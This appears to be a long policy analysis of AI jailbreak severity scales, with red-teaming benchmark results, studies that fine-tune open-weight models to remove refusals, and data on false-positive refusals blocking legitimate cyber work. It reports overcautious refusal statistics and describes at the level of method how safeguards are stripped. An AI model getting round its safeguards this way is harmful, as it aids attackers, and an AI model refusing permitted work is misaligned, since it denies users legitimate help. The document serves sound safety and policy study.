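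| Does it keep working through a long task? | None | Depth |
| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | None |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working, is the most useful addition. A shallow jailbreak works for one question and answer, a deeper one lasts through a conversation, and the deepest lasts while the model carries out a long task with little human input. Long tasks are harder to jailbreak, and mtslive notes that Mythos also differs most from other models on these tasks. A jailbreak that works only for single questions may therefore not give access to the model's most dangerous ability.

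Anthropic covers depth indirectly, by noting that a broader technique is more likely to work on every step of an attack. But a broad jailbreak may not be deep. One jailbreak might get single answers on 50 topics but fail whenever the model starts a long task, while another might get the model to carry out one kind of attack from start to finish. The first would score higher on Anthropic's breadth axis, but someone who wanted to break into a company would prefer the second.

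CNAS offers no scores and no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on each one and still disagree about the overall severity. Adding depth to Anthropic's scale would probably work better than replacing one scheme with the other.

Another omission is transferability, meaning whether the same technique works on other models. If a technique works on five companies' models and one company fixes its own, the other four are still exposed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops AI tests, recommends considering transferability before publishing details of a weakness, along with the weakness's severity, how far attackers could scale it up and how easily developers could patch it. CNAS would have the government test each reported jailbreak on other models, but neither CNAS nor Anthropic includes transferability as an axis.

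In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry framework, also in the style of CVSS. According to the headline of Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Discoverability isn't listed, though the Forum may treat it as part of ease of deployment.

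### Measuring ease and discoverability

An assessor can measure how easy a jailbreak is to use by giving the technique to people with different amounts of experience and recording how often it works. To measure discoverability, the assessor can give other testers the model without the technique and record how much time and money they spend before they find it or an equivalent. The largest public tests instead measure how hard it is to find any jailbreak in a particular model, but they still give an idea of how much time and money an attacker would need.

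*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four leading models in July 2026 by FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

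| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3 per cent to 77 per cent for Grok 4.5, about twelvefold, and from 1.8 per cent to 46 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 26-fold. A discoverability score should therefore specify the searcher's level of expertise.

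The dollar figures are the cost of a search with FAR.AI's own tools, not market prices for jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's summary, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 for cyber alone. It also describes the $58 attack as working in every field tested, but the full report contradicts this. Most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in a single field, and even expert guidance produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

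Finding none in 1,000 attempts is good evidence that universal jailbreaks are rare, but there could still be many of them. If 0.3 per cent of combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 would find none about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). FAR.AI's pool of techniques allows more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3 per cent of those would be more than 300,000.

The team also left out the often more powerful methods that refine an attack by trying it repeatedly on the target model. This may explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may also have improved the safeguards in between. Either way, $14,000 is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who searches at random but could be far too high for a skilled team.

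The security company Gray Swan has more recent figures on how often one attempt gets a model to give forbidden help. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists these results for three models released in November 2026. The last column shows how many attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of at least one success on a biological request, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to work.

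| Model | Chemical weapons requests | Biological weapons requests | Attempts for an even chance (biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |

The independence assumption may overstate an attacker's chances, since a model that has refused a question several times could keep refusing it. But the table shows why a 3 per cent success rate isn't reassuring unless the developer also notices and blocks people who keep trying.

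Gray Swan's public contest of 16 to 27 November compared 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. According to the totals listed with the contest, 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and together they had 157,308 successes, an average of about 133 each. Skill probably explains much of the difference between participants, though some may have made many more attempts than others.

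These percentages can't be used directly in a CJS score. Gray Swan's two weapons tests cover chemistry and biology, and one success may unblock only a single answer. The percentages also don't measure whether that answer would help an attacker.

Discoverability doesn't need to be measured when a jailbreak is already public. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That technique would get the highest score for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. Its overall severity level would depend mainly on whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro could do anything that attackers couldn't already do with other tools.

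### Whether adding the scores makes sense

Adding the scores together can hide one extreme value. Suppose a secret jailbreak that is difficult to use lets an expert carry out a devastating attack through a single flaw. It might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, a total of 5. A public prompt that helps slightly with many tasks might score 1, 3, 4 and 4, a total of 12. The public prompt would rank far higher, even though the secret jailbreak could do much more harm.

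Adding points is easier to defend if each point represents a multiple, because expected harm is a product of several quantities, such as the number of attackers and the harm each one does. If each point tripled the underlying quantity, adding points would multiply the quantities, since 3ᵃ × 3ᵇ = 3ᵃ⁺ᵇ. But the public prompt in the example would then be 3⁷, or about 2,200, times as risky as the secret jailbreak, which is hard to believe. Adding points also works only if a point represents the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic says only that its scale is "logarithmic in spirit".

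Under the zero rule, a jailbreak with full marks on the other three axes is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but it totals 13 out of 16 if an assessor decides that the gain is 1. The rule is sound, but it makes the choice between no gain and a slight gain the most important judgement in the process. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about where the line between the two fell.

Anthropic addresses the problem of extreme values by allowing a level to be raised. This would catch the secret jailbreak in the example, but it would also bring back the case-by-case judgement that a scale is supposed to limit. Publishing all four scores next to the level would help, because readers could then see a 4 for capability gain even when the total was low.

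### What the model can reach

Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores what the jailbroken model is connected to. A customer service chatbot and a model that can change a company's live systems would get the same score for the same jailbreak, although an attacker could do far more damage through the second.

A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so it makes sense to treat the CJS level as a starting point for each customer to adjust. CVSS works this way, but Resilient Cyber says most organisations never make the adjustment. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring System that scores AI weaknesses more broadly and focuses first on agents. It had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026 and may suit customers better.

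The objection is weaker when the attacker is the user. Someone planning a cyberattack connects the model to their own tools, so the customer's systems don't matter. CNAS's depth axis is more relevant in that case, because it covers whether the jailbreak would keep working while the model used those tools.

### Who does the scoring

Companies have a reason to give jailbreaks of their own products low scores. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that when outsiders report a weakness, AI companies listen but dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

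The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but a company that chooses the four scores can set them low from the start. The zero rule makes a low rating particularly easy to justify, since the company only has to show that another available model can do the same thing. If attackers can jailbreak one company's model for $58, its rivals can argue that jailbreaks of their own models add little. That argument may be correct, but it means that the least careful company influences everyone else's scores.

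Developers are still worth involving because they know their safeguards best, can test the model with those safeguards off, and can check their logs for signs that anyone has used the technique. The problem is letting them have the final say. CNAS proposes that CAISI, the US testing centre, and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and assess it themselves. Resilient Cyber would put an independent body in charge of the severity scale, such as OWASP, which already has members from government and industry.

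The industry seems to be moving toward self-regulation. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The body could still reduce the conflict of interest if the companies scored jailbreaks of each other's models, because Google, for example, has no reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak of an OpenAI model. But all three would benefit from a scale that produced low scores in general.

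### The record of software severity scores

CVSS's record in software security is a reason to be wary of copying it. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing them at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS and instead uses a set of decision rules called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber says EPSS can give organisations the same protection as CVSS with an eighth of the repair work.

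Severity scores are a poor guide to real-world risk because attackers never use most of the serious flaws. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes similar cases from earlier AI security research, in which researchers put great effort into capabilities that never became practical threats. It argues for assessing attackers' circumstances and the likely impact as well as technical ability.

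Log4Shell may be another example. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* quotes a US government review board that found less exploitation than many experts had predicted from the flaw's severity, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But many organisations had rushed to protect their systems, partly because the rating was so high. If those protections prevented attacks, the lower exploitation doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

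Anthropic's scale should do somewhat better than a pure severity score, because ease and discoverability both affect how likely an attack is. It still doesn't estimate that probability. EPSS can estimate it because it draws on extensive data about which software flaws attackers exploit, and no comparable public records exist for jailbreaks. Developers of closed models could start to build them by searching their logs for each reported technique and publishing how many accounts had used it, and for what. Software makers can rarely do this, because their products run on other people's machines.

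## Assessing models whose weights anyone can download

Open-weight models run on other people's machines, so their developers usually have no logs to search. They can't close a malicious user's account, add a classifier after someone reports a weakness, or make anyone delete the old version when they publish a safer one. Scoring individual jailbreaks is much less useful for these models because an attacker can remove the refusals. The assessor has to judge the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could realistically make.

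### What a developer gives up

Refusal training is the main safeguard that stays in a downloaded model, and further training can remove it. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because others can then download the modified copy. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the two models stripped of this safeguard complied with at least 89 per cent of requests.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own work, and standard tests often missed the damage. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

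Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Few people own a computer that could run it, so most users rent machines or go through a hosting company, which could check for misuse. But an attacker can choose a host that doesn't check, and smaller models catch up quickly. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best AI systems within a year.

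### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of these models' risk because an attacker can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the version a capable attacker would want by training the model further to make it as good as possible at harmful tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

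They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This describes a well-funded group better than a lone novice. It also leaves out the strongest states, which could train their own model and would gain little from gpt-oss.

The team first trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do well at biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges using a command line and several security-testing tools. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

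For biology, the team compared the result with three leading open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that didn't refuse. The o3 version represented what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model. For hacking, the team compared the result only with the ordinary o3, which refused just 0.7 per cent of the time.

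The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. It matched or slightly beat the open-weight models on most tests, and clearly beat them on one about laboratory troubleshooting. In separate tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

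Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Every version scored no higher than o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so removing its refusals didn't help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed in a live network probably couldn't.

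### How the results fed into the release

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's High threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High for biology, chemistry or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

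The reasoning depends heavily on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. That rating offers limited reassurance, because o3 had already outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own fields. If o3 should have been rated High, a model that roughly matched it in SecureBio's tests might have deserved the same rating.

The hacking comparison also left out other open-weight models, so the study couldn't show whether gpt-oss added to the hacking ability that anyone could already download. Later figures from CAISI suggest it did add some. On two hacking tests, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and 42.2, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5 and 36.0. The decision was probably still sound on hacking because the model's absolute ability was so low, but the evidence for a small marginal risk was weaker than for biology.

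The team also had fairly little specialist training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. But the team didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could eventually take open-weight models past the High threshold.

A worst-case test of an open-weight model has to hold up for much longer than a test of a closed one. If someone finds a better way to draw out a closed model's abilities a year after its release, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but OpenAI can't do that for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. A cautious assessor should therefore leave a wide margin below the threshold to allow for training methods and tools that don't exist yet.

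### How far open-weight models have advanced

Sixteen months after gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack it tried without hints, an open-weight model could carry out a similar kind of attack by itself. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, while Claude Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but the two performed similarly on these tests.

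AISI didn't need a jailbreak to run the tests, because Kimi refused none of the tasks. The test networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company.

Other open-weight models had been catching up during the autumn. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude. The research comes from Anthropic, a competitor with a clear interest in the comparison, but others have also found that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that the model had turned published security fixes for a web browser into working exploits before users received the update.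 It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

There is much less public evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, the previous Zhipu model. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received. This shows that its safeguards were weak, but not how much its answers would help someone in a laboratory.

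### How far they trail closed models

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking the best open-weight model and checking how long ago closed models reached the same score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made this comparison on hacking for Epoch AI in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, gave a similar estimate in July of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, after testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI said the gap was broadly unchanged.

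The gap in general ability looks smaller. In December, Sebastian Raschka estimated it at about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By the same measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the average gap for the year at four months.

The choice of tests affects these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open-weight models tune them to well-known tests, or because answers to public questions end up in the training data. An assessor should therefore trust a gap measured on private tests more, and shouldn't use a general score to estimate a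 gap in hacking or biology.

All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that companies have announced or released. They leave out stronger models that companies keep private, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best model in existence than estimated. This makes little difference when judging a jailbreak, because the public has no access to those private models.

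### What a few months are worth

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching up takes six months and that attackers would use a new ability for ten serious attacks a month. Perfect safeguards would prevent up to 60 attacks. An unfixable jailbreak would allow all 60 if it became public on launch day, but only 20 if it became public after four months, because the safeguards would already have prevented 40.

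Mythos 5 gives a rough real example. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot had set 4 November as the deadline for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. For the kind of attack in the British tests, restricting Mythos 5 therefore delayed attackers' access to this level of ability by a little under five months. The US export controls lasted 18 days, about an eighth of that period. Even if the controls had kept every attacker away from the two Anthropic models, they could have delayed that access only briefly.

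*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June security newsletter from Risky Business, is right that restricting one company's model cannot keep a capability scarce for long. But "moot" is too strong, because defenders can do a great deal in five months. Fasano and colleagues say that the restricted release of an earlier Mythos model let trusted partners find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

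That figure comes from Anthropic and counts the flaws found, but it doesn't show how many of them were fixed or would have been discovered by attackers. Fixes also take time to reach users, and Epoch AI's test with GLM-5.3 shows that a published fix can guide an attacker. The head start helps organisations that install updates quickly the most, and does very little for those that leave old software running for years.

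A steady gap of a few months also gives defenders a continuing advantage if they get each new closed model first. As a rough guide, if the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lead of four to seven months means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8).

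Restricting a model would also prevent biological misuse during those months, but defenders could do much less with the extra time, because developing a vaccine usually takes far longer than the current gap between closed and open-weight models. Defenders who want to protect people after open-weight models catch up have to start preparing well before a dangerous closed model appears.

Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks that in 2027 open-weight models will probably have the hacking abilities of today's best closed models. If so, a developer should fix a serious jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra quickly, because most of the benefit of a fix comes before attackers can download a model with the same abilities.

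### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The developer of an open-weight model can control what the model learns before release, but not what happens to it afterward. If the model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker can't get that knowledge by removing its refusals. The attacker would have to teach the model, which should be harder.

Mild filtering of training data did little in the case of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. After the team trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no substantial effect.

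This is unsurprising, because if a fact appears in 1,000 documents and a developer removes half of them, the model can still learn it from the rest. The result is good evidence against removing only some of the biology data, but weak evidence against removing dangerous topics thoroughly.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models could withstand with earlier protections added after training. The filtering caused no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities.

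This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive in an open-weight model, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool, so filtering might do little to hinder an attacker who already has the right documents. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the study, and a larger model may be better at working out the missing facts from the science that remains. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget of at least a million dollars, which would pay for far more retraining than these models faced.

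### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking ability

Moonshot tried removing training data from a much more capable model, to limit its hacking ability rather than its knowledge of biology. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter summary of the company's announcement, that the model's ability to exploit flaws had risen steadily during later training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

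Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and it tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results for four models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
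| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points. Without it, the model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The higher failure rate might matter to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw, but much less to one who can pick from many.

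Moonshot says it didn't want its open release to push the limits of hacking ability. It reports that the released model scored below DeepSeek, which people could already download, and that the version without the removal would have scored above it. So the removal probably prevented a small increase in what attackers could get for free, though it left them with a very capable model. Moonshot chose and ran the test itself, and DeepSeek might score differently on another one.

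The comparison doesn't show how much thorough filtering from the start could achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so removing data from the later stages couldn't take away what K3 had already learned. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because much of what a model needs to find and exploit a software flaw is ordinary programming skill. A model can program well without knowing how to work with biological viruses.

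Moonshot's figures also describe the model as released, before anyone had tried to restore the missing skill. Public material on software security is plentiful, and training a model this large is expensive but within reach of the attacker that OpenAI imagined. The 81 per cent is therefore a starting point for a worst-case estimate. To make that estimate, Moonshot or an outside tester would have to train the released model on security tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how much of the 9.5 points it regains.

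## Weighing the risk against the benefits of access

When Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, it also made the model somewhat less able to help people protect their own software. Most restrictions make a model less useful to legitimate users in some way, and an assessor needs at least a rough estimate of that loss before recommending a restriction.

People arguing about "access" often conflate wide access to a closed model, which the developer can still restrict or withdraw, with public release of the weights, which is permanent. Someone can consistently favour wide access and oppose releasing the weights, because most people only want to use a capable model and don't need its weights for that.

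### What defenders gain from closed models

The best-measured benefit is in software security. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla then used the stronger Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a later version, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May. The two searches weren't a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may have put more effort into the second. But Mozilla was fixing its own product and had little reason to fix flaws that weren't real.

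Anthropic's overall totals are much larger and much harder to check. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the company's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part.

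Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for that part. The figures below run to 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells data on software flaws, divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate of 0.6 per cent. That is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. On the dashboard's figures, they have patched about 12 per cent of what Anthropic reported to them. (VulnCheck gets its lower number of fixes by counting individual entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which don't add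 up to the dashboard's total.)

VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the findings are better supported. The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to them. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Maintainers also rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the findings that both had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

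VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, and it doubts that the rest were much use to them. The low count is weak evidence for that doubt, because attackers never use most serious flaws, and a flaw fixed in time would look the same in the data as one that was never dangerous.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they can't fix flaws as fast as it reports them. A model that is better at finding flaws doesn't help them much, but it helps far more when an organisation can repair its own code. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two counts cover different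 kinds of flaw, but they suggest that giving many organisations a fairly good model can be as useful as giving a few the best one.

The benefit of a model, like its risk, has to be measured against a baseline, such as what other models can do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without details. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos does find flaws better than Anthropic's own older model, but they don't include other companies' models. Organisations also spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), so they apparently thought the publicly available models weren't good enough.

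Most other uses of a capable model have nothing to do with attacks. People use models to translate, write software and analyse medical images, and one Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A narrow safeguard leaves nearly all of these uses available, while a shutdown ends them. To take an invented example, if five million people each lost a dollar's worth of work a day by falling back on a weaker model, the loss over the 18 days of the June controls would be $90 million, even though hardly any of them would have noticed much difference.

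### What public weights add

The June order also showed one advantage of having a model's weights. Fable 5's users lost access to it overnight, whereas nobody can remove a model from an organisation that has downloaded it. This permanence makes open weights dangerous, but it is also valuable to anyone who depends on a model, including researchers. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, after which researchers can't repeat experiments on them. They also note that the safeguards on closed models make some research impossible.

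Public weights let outsiders inspect a model without the developer's permission. NTIA considers access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though not enough for a thorough audit. To find out where a model's biases came from, for example, researchers also need its training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom release. A developer that keeps its weights private can still let auditors examine them, but it chooses the auditors.

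A hospital or a security team can train an open-weight model on its own records without sending them to another company. NTIA gives the example of a threat-detection model that specialists built this way. The privacy benefit is smaller for models as large as Kimi K3, because most users would have to trust a hosting company with their data.

Open weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk of relying on one model to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which exposed a huge number of computers because so many used processors from the same makers. They expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on models, but not among chipmakers. They also value letting more people decide what a model may do, since the developer of a closed model decides this for every user.

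Even a downloaded model may have been trained to misbehave, so the security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, wants trusted providers to offer both hosted and open-weight models. The worry about hidden training is reasonable for Western organisations while the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

Nobody has a good estimate of these benefits. Özcan and colleagues admit that direct evidence is limited and turn to related fields. They cite one estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, and another that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU. Neither estimate covers AI models. Even a good estimate for open-weight models as a whole wouldn't settle whether a developer should release the next one, because the benefit of a new release is only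 what it adds to the models people already have. A small company that wants to sort its private documents, for example, may gain almost nothing from a new model that can also write exploits.

### What false positives cost

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The programme offers vetted users three levels of looser safeguards. Anthropic tested them with 50 demanding cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, and The Hacker News reports the results:

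- Without vetting, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, they blocked 46.
- With Red Team Access, for authorised attempts to break into systems, they blocked none. The model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards at all.

A professional who hasn't been vetted therefore gets no help with 34 tasks that the model can do. Vetting doesn't solve this for everyone, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access, according to an Anthropic help page. An independent tester with a client's written permission to attack its network would still find most such tasks blocked. These figures aren't false positive rates, because Anthropic intends to block offensive work by unvetted users, and measuring false positives requires a set of harmless requests.

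In early 2025 Anthropic reported that an earlier classifier, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Even an increase that small can block many more harmless requests than malicious ones, because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones and blocks 0.38 per cent of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and about 3,800 harmless ones, or 40 harmless requests for every malicious one. If each false positive wastes $5 of somebody's time, the classifier has to avert at least $200 of expected harm per malicious request it blocks to break even. Blocking help with a pathogen could easily avert that much, but blocking help with a routine network scan might not. Fable 5's classifiers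 have a much wider safety margin, so their ratio could be far worse.

Rescorla also mentions that people refused for no good reason have an incentive to try again. Retrying makes the refusal less harmful to them, since it may work, but it also makes honest users look more like persistent attackers in the developer's logs.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. The index is a weighted mean in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones, and part of it tests whether the refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques.

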